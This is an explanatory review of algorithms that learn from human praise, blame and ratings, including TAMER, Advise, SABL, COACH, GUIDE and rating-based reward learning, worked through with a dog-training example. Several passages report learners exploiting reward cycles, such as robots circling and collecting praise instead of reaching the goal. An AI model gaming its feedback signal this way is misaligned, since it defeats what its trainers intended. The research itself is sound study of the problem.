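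*Social is special* instead draws evidence from what happens when the teacher leaves. A mother encourages a toddler who is trying to open a box, then has to go, and the child keeps trying until the box opens. A child who was only collecting encouragement would have had no reason to continue. A machine that keeps learning after its teacher falls silent, and counts silence as zero reward, will gradually unlearn what it was taught.

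### A learner that hardly looks ahead

A learner gains from a loop only if it looks ahead, so a designer can discourage loops by lowering the discount factor γ. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier systems for learning from people had all discounted future reward more heavily than usual, a pattern nobody had pointed out. TAMER sets γ to 0 and picks the action it expects to bring the highest immediate reward.

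To test the effect of γ, Knox and Stone first took 19 reward models from the people who had trained the simulated car, and had a learner collect reward from each model at different values of γ. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The learner still collected more predicted praise per attempt than at γ = 0, so it had succeeded at its objective. But these people had trained a learner with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback if they had watched the car go round in circles.

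The next experiment therefore used live training. Online workers pressed one key to reward a simulated robot and another to punish it as it moved through a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each worker trained a robot with one of five discount factors (γ), chosen at random. Robots with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1 were significantly less likely to complete the task five times than robots with γ = 0. Of the 42 workers, 35 had created a loop that a learner with γ = 1 would exploit. In every group, the robots that never reached the goal had received the highest ratio of praise to blame.

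With γ at 0.99 or 1, most workers gave more blame than praise, and one worker with a robot at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be consistent with the finding that people don't adapt their marks to a reward maximiser. Ho and colleagues looked at praise for correct steps, and a trainer whose robot wanders has more to punish, so can scold more often without praising correct steps any less.

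The lower γ is, the more the teacher has to look ahead for the learner. If γ = 0, a treat at the door teaches the dog nothing about what to do on the start tile, so someone who recognises a good result but not the steps that lead to it can't teach this learner. A compromise such as γ = 0.7 did not do significantly worse than zero in small groups, but at that setting a reward six steps ahead counts for only 12 per cent of its value.

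### A task that never ends

The dog avoids the door because going in means giving up all future praise. Knox and Stone removed this disadvantage by making the goal lead straight back to the start, so the session never ends. In the yard, a dog that keeps completing the path then earns +1 at every step, which is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ at γ = 0.9. Shuttling outside the door is still worth 4.7, so the dog goes in. If a teacher is too generous by the same amount at every step of an endless session, the value of every behaviour rises equally, and the best behaviour does not change.

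For this experiment they used VI-TAMER, an algorithm that builds a model of the trainer's marks and plans with it. It repeatedly updates the value of each cell by the rule

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

where $\hat{R}(s,a)$ is the mark the model predicts for an action and $s'$ is the cell that the action leads to. The algorithm goes through the whole maze about 40 times between one step and the next, so the robot nearly always has the best plan for the marks so far. If it still misbehaves, the fault lies in what it is trying to maximise and not in slow learning.

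With 20 to 23 people in each group, robots did about equally well at every γ below 1, and best at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first success in training such a far-sighted learner with human reward alone. They then tested whether the successful robots had learned more than a route. Started from each of ten cells off the best route, 18 of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 reached the goal every time. When an obstacle blocked the usual way, nine of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower settings. The far-sighted robots had learned something about where the goal was, which was the intended benefit of treating marks as reward.

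Going through every cell 40 times per step is easy with 30 cells but takes too much computation in most real tasks, where algorithms instead concentrate on situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone tried a planner of that kind, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They again suspect the preference for praise. Every cell starts with a value of zero, praise raises the value of the cells the robot has visited, and the robot then prefers those cells to ones it has never tried. The improvement was also limited for the car, which did better in an endless session at most settings but still did badly when γ was above 0.9.

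An endless session also doesn't help the owner who praises every path tile in either direction. Shuttling and completing the path are then both worth 10, so the dog has no reason to go in unless the owner gives extra reward at the door.

Another option is to make every mark negative, so that the learner gets a higher return by ending the task sooner. This works only if success is the quickest way to end it. At −1 per step and γ = 0.9, the dog's discounted total for the six steps to the house is about −4.7, but if there is an open gate beside the start tile, the total for leaving through it is only −1. In their final experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. Across four groups of about 15 people, the endless version with full planning again did best.

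### Separate buttons for hints and encouragement

Thomaz and her colleagues suggested letting the teacher send hints and encouragement separately from reward. In another paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal describe a version of Sophie that accepts guidance as its own signal. The person right-clicks on an object, and Sophie tries to choose an action that involves it. Learning improved significantly on several measures.

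*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) reports that the follow-up studies involved 200 people. In one of them, Sophie looked back and forth between objects before acting, and people gave more guidance when she had many options and less when she had few. Another change made Sophie undo her last action, if she could, after a negative mark, which made learning more efficient. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extends TAMER so that a person can scold a robot for what it is about to do. If the person can tell what that is, the robot can learn to avoid an accident without having one.

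These signals are useful, but guidance requires the teacher to know which object should come next. Identifying that object is already part of giving an instruction, and a teacher who can only judge may not be able to do it.

Thomaz and colleagues also planned a separate button for general encouragement, so that "Doing good Sophie!" would not count as feedback on the last action. People would have to sort their reactions while they watch, and in the first study they freely reinterpreted the controls. The button would remove praise unrelated to the task. But the owner who says "good dog" at each step along the path is giving honest feedback about the task and would press the ordinary button, so the dog would still earn more reward by going back and forth than by going in.

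## Praise and blame as comments on an action

The dog stays outside the door because it adds up its marks. If it treated each mark as a comment on the step it had just taken, it would go in, since the owner praises going in and doesn't praise stepping back.

A comment can still mean different things. When the owner says "good dog" as the dog steps up from the start tile, the praise may measure how good the step was, so that warm praise means a better step than faint praise. It may only identify the step as right, in which case its warmth makes no difference. Or it may mean that the step is better than what the dog usually does. In all three cases, the dog should step up more often after the first "good dog", but the owner's meaning begins to matter when the praise gets fainter or stops.

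### A mark as the value of an action

In TAMER, the learner treats the teacher's marks as measurements and considers only the next one. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reason that an attentive teacher considers an action's consequences before marking it, so the learner doesn't need to plan. It only has to predict the mark the teacher would give each action, which is a supervised learning problem.

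The learner keeps a model, written $\hat{H}(s,a)$, of the mark it expects for taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each step it checks whether the teacher has given a mark $h$ since the last one. If so, it moves its prediction for the last action part of the way towards that mark:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[h - \hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prediction moves. The learner then takes the action with the highest prediction in its new state, and the loop repeats. In large tasks, the model predicts from features of the situation, so a mark for one action also changes the predictions for similar ones.

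Suppose all predictions start at zero, α is 0.5, and the dog at the start tile happens to step right, into the garden. The owner gives −1, and the prediction for that step falls to −0.5. Next time, going up has a higher prediction, zero, so the dog tries it, and a mark of +1 raises that prediction to 0.5. Knox and Stone found that disapproval alone led to enough exploration in their tasks, but they add that a learner needs another way to explore if the teacher is unaware of some actions or doesn't know their value. A teacher who can recognise a backflip but couldn't perform one is often in that position, and the learner may then stop exploring too soon because of early approval.

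People can easily judge a move in Tetris. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reports that an early version of this method cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that had no teacher.

### Which action the mark was for

According to MacGlashan and colleagues, people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds takes between 6 and 24 more actions in that time. If it attributed praise or blame to its latest action, it would nearly always choose the wrong one.

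TAMER spreads a mark over several recent actions. The designer assumes a probability distribution for the delay between an action and its mark, and each action gets a weight equal to the probability that the mark was meant for it. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) assumes that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely. An action that started two seconds before the mark and ended one second before it gets a weight of 1/3.8, or 0.26. An action that took up the last second gets 0.8/3.8, or 0.21, because the distribution excludes delays shorter than 0.2 seconds. An action that ended more than four seconds before the mark gets a weight of zero.

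The original TAMER and Deep TAMER use these weights differently. TAMER adjusts its model to reduce the error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[h - \sum_j w_j \hat{H}(s_j,a_j)\Big]^2,$$

so the weighted sum of its predictions has to match the mark. Deep TAMER compares the mark with each action separately, using $w_j[\hat{H}(s_j,a_j) - h]^2$. Suppose two actions share a mark of +1 with weights of one half each. Predictions of 1 and 1 satisfy TAMER, but so do 2 and 0, so later marks can still settle which action earned the praise. Deep TAMER pulls both predictions towards 1, and an action that did nothing useful keeps its share until the learner repeats it without the other and gets a worse mark. Warnell and colleagues chose this version because they suspect that people mean their marks to apply to individual actions.

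Deep TAMER also replaces the simple model with a neural network that takes game screens as input. Two successive screens contain 51,200 numbers, too many for the network to learn from a person's marks alone. So the designers first trained part of the network, without any marks, to compress screens into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. During training, the program also stores every mark and learns from the stored marks again every ten steps. People gave a mark about once in 25 steps, so the program made more updates from old marks than from new ones.

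Nine people used Deep TAMER to train a program to play the Atari game Bowling. Each had ten minutes of practice followed by a 15-minute session. Six of them trained a program that bowled better than they did, and the average score after 15 minutes was higher than a professional game tester's. The original TAMER, which uses a simpler model, learned nothing useful from the screens in the same time. This is good evidence that a teacher can judge actions without being able to choose them well, although judging is easy in bowling because the number of fallen pins shows how good the throw was.

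The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, so their marks came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. In a smaller comparison, Warnell and colleagues tried a delay distribution suggested by earlier work, with an average of about half a second, and the programs learned less well. That distribution puts less than 1 per cent of its weight on delays above two seconds, while the one between 0.2 and 4 seconds puts about half there. The right delay therefore depends on what teachers are waiting to see as well as on their reflexes. A four-second window will miss the decisive action if the result takes a minute to appear.

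### A mark as a noisy label

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues object to turning "yes, that's right" into a number, because there is no obvious way to choose the number. Their algorithm, Advise, treats the teacher's feedback as a label of right or wrong for an action. It assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$, the teacher's reliability, and that errors are independent.

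Say $C$ is 0.8 and the dog has no idea whether going up is right. If it is, the owner says "right" 80 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, 20 per cent of the time. One "right" therefore makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. A second makes them 16 to 1 and a third 64 to 1, while each "wrong" divides them by four. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so ten "rights" and seven "wrongs" leave the dog exactly as confident as three "rights" alone. If Δ is that difference, the probability that the action is right is

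$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

For $C = 0.8$ and Δ = 3, this is 0.512/0.520, or about 0.985. The figure is too high if the three marks repeat one mistake, as with the owner who misremembered the routine. Advise also requires a value for $C$, although a learner can sometimes estimate it.

The formula treats each action separately, so several actions may be right at once. If the designer assumes that only one is right, blame for one action becomes evidence for the others. Suppose the dog on the middle tile of the top row has heard "wrong" once for going left and twice for going down, and has never tried going right. Going left, down and right then have relative weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1, so the probability that going right is correct is 76 per cent. An owner's "no" allowed the same kind of elimination in the ten-move routine, but this version tolerates mistakes.

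Griffith and colleagues run Advise next to a program that learns from a written reward, such as the score in a game. They multiply the two sets of probabilities and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If the estimated chance that going up is best is 30 per cent based on the score so far and 98.5 per cent based on the owner's marks, the combined probability is about 96 per cent. A confident estimate from one source outweighs an uncertain one from the other. As the program gains experience of the game, its own estimates become more certain, and the teacher's marks count for less.

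The researchers tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. When the teacher marked every action correctly, Advise improved learning more than any of three methods that turned marks into numbers. It also did best when only 55 per cent of the marks were correct. When the teacher marked half the actions and 80 per cent of those marks were correct, Advise did best in Frogger, but a method that adds the marks to the program's action values did better in Pac-Man. The comparison favoured Advise because it always had the correct value of $C$, while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher.

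Human teachers did better than a simulated one in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to mark the moves in videos of Pac-Man, then gave the marks to Advise with $C$ set to 0.7. On one board, learners averaged 462 points per game with the human marks, 444 with the simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. The simulated teacher marked every departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, while people also approved of other good moves. This casts doubt on the assumption that only one action is right, since the teacher that fitted it gave the less useful marks.

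### The meaning of silence

The teachers in that study gave no mark for about 30 per cent of the moves. When there is no mark, TAMER makes no update, because the teacher may have looked away or been satisfied and left. Advise also leaves its counts unchanged. Both methods lose information if the teacher uses silence deliberately, like a dog trainer who gives treats for correct moves and nothing for wrong ones.

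Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found that many people teach this way. They counted how often people marked correct and incorrect actions in 227 online training sessions. In 125 sessions, people marked most correct actions but left most incorrect ones unmarked. In 93, they marked most actions of both kinds. In only 6 did they punish most errors and leave most correct actions unmarked, and in the remaining 3 they seldom responded to either.

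Their algorithm is SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, which first appeared in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. It extends the idea of a noisy label to silence with three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after judging an action right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after judging it wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The chances of silence are then

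$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

An owner who praises most good steps and rarely scolds might have $\mu^+ = 0.1$, $\mu^- = 0.9$ and ε = 0.1. Silence then follows a right step 18 per cent of the time and a wrong one 82 per cent of the time, so each silence makes the odds 4.6 to 1 that the step was wrong. Praise makes the odds 9 to 1 that the step was right. Silence is therefore nearly as informative as praise or scolding. If the owner responds to good and bad steps equally often, $\mu^+$ equals $\mu^-$ and the dog learns nothing from silence.

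For each action that might be right in a situation, SABL multiplies the probabilities of the teacher's responses so far, including silences. It then picks the action that makes those responses most likely. A second version, I-SABL, also learns the teacher's habits during training. If silences tend to follow actions that the teacher has scolded at other times, silence probably means disapproval. In user studies, both versions learned from less feedback than algorithms that treat praise and blame as numbers.

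Cederborg and colleagues tested whether instructions can determine what a teacher's silence means. They told half of their teachers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. They then varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating it as approval gave better results, even when the teachers had been told it would count as criticism. But the videos the teachers judged showed fairly competent play, so most moves that drew no mark were better than a random move. Marking every move in the videos as good also worked better than marking every one as bad. The result may therefore depend on the quality of play in the videos as much as on what people mean by silence.

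### A mark as an advantage

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that, apart from errors, the same action gets the same mark throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a preprogrammed virtual dog. People on a crowdsourcing site watched the dog walk to a goal three times and marked every step on a scale from −50 to +50. On its first two walks, the dog either cut through a forbidden area, took a roundabout route that avoided it, or took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route, whatever marks it had received.

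The first step of that last walk was the same for everyone, but its mean mark was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after middling behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Boredom could explain why people in previous studies gave less praise as training went on, but it can't explain why people here praised a step after one history and punished the same step after another.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that an action's advantage over the learner's current behaviour is a good model of such marks. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate it with three actions. Suppose that cutting through the garden has a value of 1, a long detour 2, and the direct path 3, and that the dog behaves well after the first step. The mark for taking the detour then depends on the dog's habits:

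| What the dog nearly always does | Its average prospect | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts through the garden | 1 | +1 |
| Takes the detour | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the direct path | 3 | −1 |

The owner praises the detour while it is an improvement, stops commenting on it once it is a habit, and scolds the dog for it after the dog has learned the path. The detour's value stays at 2 throughout. Professional animal trainers learn to teach this way, rewarding a rough attempt at first and expecting more later.

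The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. Under the formula, a dog that always takes the detour should get a mark near zero for it, but people gave this dog the lowest average mark of the three. The difference between the marks after middling and after good behaviour was not reliable, so the experiment shows only that praise for improvement turns into blame when the dog does not improve. The researchers also told people beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have encouraged them to compare its behaviour with that description.

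COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, builds on the advantage interpretation. It has no model of the teacher. It adjusts the policy directly after each mark $f$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\,\frac{f}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, and $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which to change them to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, blame moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ gives more weight to marks on rare actions, which would otherwise have too little influence because the teacher sees them less often. Suppose the dog has a preference score for each of two actions and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If it goes up half the time and α is 0.1, one mark of +1 for going up raises the probability of that action from 50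 to 52.5 per cent.

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the marks satisfy, on average,

$$E[f] = Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s),$$

where $v(s)$ can be any quantity that is the same for every action in the state. Setting it to the state value gives the advantage. The proof allows other choices because making one action more likely must make the rest less likely, so an equal bonus for every action cancels out on average. An owner who is too generous about every step from a given tile, to the same degree, still teaches COACH the right policy.

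The condition also requires the teacher to know the learner's policy, which people can only estimate from its actions, and to give marks in proportion to differences in return. Practical versions of COACH also apply marks to earlier actions, which raises further problems. Shah, Halpern and colleagues, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether teachers give rewards, labels for the right policy or advantages. They proposed an episodic version and proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback.

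In a simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues, the best algorithm depended on the kind of mark. They gave three kinds to COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that collects reward, in a larger version of the yard. When the marks were rewards for the task itself, mostly for reaching the goal, Q-learning did best. When every correct step earned praise, Q-learning fell into reward cycles and TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the marks were advantages, COACH did best, and 29 per cent of the TAMER runs never improved. However, this version of TAMER added each mark to a running total instead of moving a prediction towards it, so the result is weaker evidence about the original algorithm. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, conclude that convergence depends critically on whether teachers give the kind of feedback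 an algorithm assumes. They suggest that learners could try to infer which kind they are getting.

### A robot that unlearned what its teacher praised

MacGlashan and colleagues next trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the teacher used a game controller to give marks of +1, +4 or −1. To allow for the teacher's reaction time, the program applied each mark to the robot's action six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. It also kept an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less. With a mark of +1 or −1, an action from a second earlier counted about a fifth as much as the latest one. With a +4, even an action from a minute earlier kept over 80 per cent of its weight, so the teacher could reward a whole manoeuvre at once.

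With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or hiding from it. In the fourth, the robot went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. For the fifth, the teacher borrowed a method from animal training. The teacher first trained the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it +4 for the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

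TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two. While learning how to act near the cylinder, the robot forgot some of what it had learned about the ball. To find out why, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a simpler task in which the robot should stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying by the ball, then trained it to approach the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it once for this, it drove forward.

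The praise had lowered TAMER's prediction. Suppose TAMER predicted a mark of 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. With α = 0.5, a mark of 1 for staying lowers that prediction to 3, so driving forward now has the higher predicted mark. TAMER compares each mark with its prediction, so praise below the prediction lowers it, whereas COACH compares each mark with zero, so any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

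The trials are a weaker test of COACH than of TAMER's flaw. One of the researchers did all the training and gave less praise as the robot improved, which is the teaching style COACH assumes. The two-object demonstration of TAMER's flaw doesn't depend on the teacher's skill, because the flaw follows from the update rule.

### When the praise stops

An owner who has taught the dog to step up from the start tile will eventually stop praising it for doing so. The dog should keep stepping up, but whether it does depends on how it interprets marks. The next table compares the algorithms under the same settings as before. It also includes the case of an owner who raises the standard and scolds the dog for an action they have praised three times.

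| Algorithm | Silence after a mastered action | Faint praise for it | One scolding after three full praises |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | No change | Prediction falls towards the faint mark | Prediction falls from 0.88 to −0.06 |
| Advise | No change | Counts as another "right" | Probability of being right falls from 0.985 to 0.94 |
| SABL, with a teacher who rarely scolds | Evidence that the action is wrong | Counts as another "right" | Odds of being right fall from 729 to 1 to 81 to 1 |
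| COACH | No change | Small push towards the action | Push away from the action |

If the owner stops praising the dog all at once, TAMER still works. But if the praise fades, the dog can choose the wrong action without ever being blamed. Suppose it is on a path tile where it expects +1 for going on and +0.4 for turning back, because the owner once praised it for staying on the path. The owner's marks for going on now drop to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The dog's prediction for going on falls to 0.8, then 0.5, then 0.35, which is below the 0.4 it expects for turning back, so it turns back.

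SABL can come to treat a correct step as wrong if the owner goes silent. If the dog has earned five praises for a step, the odds that the step is right are about 59,000 to 1. Each silence divides them by 4.6, so after eight silences the odds favor the step being wrong. The algorithm has correctly learned that this owner's silence means disapproval, but that was true only while the dog was still learning. I-SABL can revise its estimate of how often the owner stays silent about right actions, but it uses a single rate for the whole of training, when at least two are needed to describe this owner.

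Advise handles fading praise well because it counts praises and scoldings but ignores their strength. For the same reason, it is slow to follow a rising standard and needs three scoldings to cancel three praises. COACH handles both fading praise and a rising standard. If the owner falls silent, it leaves the policy unchanged, as the advantage interpretation requires, since a mastered action has an advantage of zero. COACH therefore learns nothing from silence while the dog is still making mistakes, although most of the teachers in the study by Loftin and colleagues used silence to signal mistakes.

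Teachers did give less feedback over time in trials of Deep COACH, a version of the algorithm for neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how two of the researchers used it to train a character in the game Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took fewer than 100 marks of praise or blame and 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers gave mostly blame at first and almost no marks by the end, and the character kept to its task. When they trained the character with Deep TAMER instead, in some patrol sessions it lost the behavior it had learned and never regained it.

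Deep COACH also had brief lapses, when the character wandered through the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute them to updates from stored experience. The algorithm saves each mark with up to ten of the steps before it and learns from them repeatedly, adjusting for how likely the current policy would be to take those steps. This adjustment doesn't change the mark, so if the dog earned praise for taking the detour back when it was still trampling flowers, the stored praise would stay positive and keep encouraging the detour after the dog had learned the path.

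### Marks at every moment

A teacher with buttons can express only a few values, and only when pressing one. In *GUIDE*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), people instead hold a mouse pointer over a scale while they watch, and its position gives a mark at every step. Because the marks are continuous, the program can correct for the delay by shifting them all back by a fixed time. The researchers tried this on themselves and settled on two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games.

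GUIDE then adds each mark to the score from the game and gives the sum to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with γ = 0.99. People comment continuously on the learner's actions, but the learner accumulates the comments as reward, which brings back the risk of reward cycles. In the maze games the learner lost a point for every step, gained ten for reaching its target, and had at most 15 seconds per attempt. These rules discourage lingering but don't rule it out if the person's approval outweighs the step penalty.

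Fifty people with no training in the tasks or the algorithm each gave marks for ten minutes per game. In one maze game the learner had to find a treasure, and in the other it had to catch a character that ran away. Zhang and colleagues report that GUIDE's success rates were up to 30 per cent higher than those of the same algorithm without human marks. GUIDE's average success rate across all 50 people was also up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an updated version of Deep TAMER. The methods did about equally well in bowling. The maze results show that untrained people can speed up learning, but they don't settle how a learner should interpret marks, because GUIDE also learned from the game's score, while Deep TAMER learned only from the person's marks.

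People differed a good deal as teachers. Before the games, they took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes, and the 15 who scored highest trained better learners. Faster reactions were associated with better results in the chasing game. Zhang and colleagues think this is because quick marks are easier to match to the right action. GUIDE shifts everyone's marks by the same amount of time, so a slow teacher's marks are matched to the wrong moments.

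In GUIDE, after ten minutes, a neural network trained to predict the person's marks takes over and trains the learner for ten more. The method assumes that a person always gives the same mark for the same action in the same state, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's criteria often change during training. The training signal stops adapting when the person leaves. If that person praised clumsy turns at first because they were an improvement, the network may still reward them after the learner can do better. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists as unresolved how the speed at which such a signal adapts relates to the learner's stability.

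## Yes-or-no marks and numerical ratings

An owner who sees the dog take the path one day and a clean but roundabout route the next might say "good dog" both times. If asked for a mark out of ten, the owner could score the two walks differently, so a designer has to decide whether to ask teachers for a yes-or-no mark or a numerical rating.

A *binary mark* has two values, such as good and bad. A *scalar* mark, or grade, is a point on a longer scale, such as 0 to 10. Either can apply to one action or to a segment, and researchers usually call a grade for a segment a *rating*. A binary mark carries at most one bit of information, while a whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries up to $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits.

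A rating conveys 3.5 bits only if the teacher uses all eleven scores equally often and consistently. In practice, one owner may give a 7 to behavior that another would give a 5. A scale from 0 to 10 also has no obvious point where praise ends and blame begins, which matters to a learner such as TAMER. If all its predictions start at zero and the dog gets 2 out of 10 for walking into the garden, its prediction for that step will rise above those for steps the dog hasn't tried.

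### The same clips, marked twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, compared yes-or-no marks with numerical ratings for a robot arm that had to reach and press a button. They filmed a partly trained robot making 100 moves and showed 90 crowdworkers the series of clips twice in a row, without telling them that it repeated. Half of the crowdworkers marked each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

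The people who marked clips good or bad gave a clip the same mark both times in 76.3 per cent of cases. Those with the scale repeated their exact score only 25.2 per cent of the time, but came within one point 58.2 per cent of the time and within two points 77.7 per cent of the time. Coming within two points is harder to do by chance than repeating a good-or-bad mark, since random scores would do so 40 per cent of the time and random marks would match half the time.

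A rough model can estimate how much information such unsteady scores could carry. Suppose a teacher has a score in mind but is equally likely to give any score within two points of it. Two scores given with the same score in mind match exactly 20 per cent of the time, come within one point 52 per cent of the time and within two points 76 per cent of the time, which is close to what people did. If the teacher uses the whole scale evenly, each score carries about 1.1 bits. A teacher who gives the wrong binary mark 13.7 per cent of the time is as consistent as the people in the binary group, and each of those marks carries at most 0.42 of a bit. The scores could therefore be more than twice as informative as the binary marks, at least about what the teacher had in mind.

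A learner also has to work out what each teacher means by a score. Yu and colleagues compared pairs of people within each group and found that the overall pattern of marks differed significantly in 58 per cent of pairs who gave binary marks and 84 per cent of pairs who gave scores. Part of that gap may arise because a finer scale makes differences easier to detect. Scores also changed more than binary marks between the two showings. However, the researchers found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of mark tracked the quantities that TAMER, policy shaping and COACH try to learn from.

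They then trained a separate TAMER learner on each person's marks and ran each learner ten times on the real robot, where the return could range from −50 to 14. With raw scores, minus 5 so that low ones became negative, the average return was about 0.9 lower than with binary marks. But when a program called STEADY rescaled the scores first, the average was 4.22 higher than with binary marks.

STEADY sorts each teacher's scores into a good group and a bad group. It splits the first 20 at their average, then adds each new score to whichever group keeps the two further apart. TAMER receives the label, good or bad, multiplied by a weight that depends on where the score lies in its group. A 6 can therefore count as praise from a strict teacher and blame from a lenient one. Treating every score above 5 as good for all teachers led to an average return 4.99 lower than STEADY's. The scores therefore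 contained extra information, but TAMER could use it only after a program had estimated the score at which each teacher's praise began. The evidence comes from one easy task, and the teachers watched recordings, so they never saw the robot respond to their scores.

### Turning ratings into a reward

To learn from ratings of whole walks, the learner adjusts its reward model until the total reward it predicts for a walk, the predicted return $\hat G$, agrees with the rating. Methods differ in what they count as agreement, which matters when teachers use the scale differently. Suppose two owners rate the same four walks:

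| Walk | Lenient owner | Strict owner |
|---|---|---|
| Along the path and into the house | 10 | 6 |
| Along the path, but stops at the door | 9 | 3 |
| Through the garden and into the house | 7 | 2 |
| Round and round the garden | 6 | 0 |

The owners rank the walks in the same order. *Regression* does not use this agreement. It treats each rating $y$ as a measurement and reduces the squared error $(\hat G - y)^2$. If both owners rate every walk, the averages are 8, 6, 4.5 and 3, which keep the same order. But if only the strict owner rates the first walk and only the lenient owner rates the third, the model learns to rate the garden route (7) above the path (6).

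White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat ratings as classes, such as bad, neutral and good. Their method rescales predicted returns to lie between 0 and 1 and divides that range at boundaries $B_0, B_1, \dots$. The probability that the teacher puts a walk in class $i$ is then

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\hat G - B_i)(\hat G - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\hat G - B_j)(\hat G - B_{j+1})}},$$

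where $k$ controls how sharply the classes separate. Take three classes of equal width and $k = 30$. A walk with a predicted return of 0.5, the middle of the range for "neutral", has a 93 per cent chance of that rating. At 0.35, just above the lower boundary, the chance is 58 per cent. Training makes the teacher's actual ratings more probable, so it moves every neutral walk towards 0.5, even if some were clearly better than others.

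Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that this method ignores the order of the classes, so that a 3 is no closer to a 4 than to a 1. An ordinary classifier does ignore the order, but this method places the classes along a single scale of returns. In the three-class example, predicting the middle of "neutral" for a good walk gives an error of about 3.4, and the middle of "bad" gives 13.4. Wu and colleagues combine the class method with regression and learn the balance between the two during training. In six simulated tasks, the combination usually did better than either method alone, but a program generated the ratings from the true reward, so the simulations included no teachers with different scales.

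A third option is to use only the order. R4, a method from Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, picks one walk from each rating class, ranks the walks by predicted return and compares the ranks with the classes. The strict owner's four ratings become classes 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the model predicts returns of 5, 2, 3 and 0, the ranks are 3, 1, 2 and 0, and the average squared error is

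$$\frac{0^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2}{4} = 0.5.$$

The lenient owner's ratings produce the same classes and error. A rank jumps when one return overtakes another, so R4 uses a smoothed ranking that changes gradually, and the learner can compute which way to adjust the model.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no mistakes, the error is smallest for exactly those reward functions that put the classes in the right order. The class method can rule out the teacher's true reward because it pulls returns to the middle of each class. If the ratings are noisy, R4 fits the average rating of each walk, so random mistakes do little harm as long as better walks get higher ratings on average. But R4 needs each rating labelled with the person who gave it. If a designer pools the strict owner's 6 for the path with the lenient owner's 7 for the garden, R4 also learns the wrong order.

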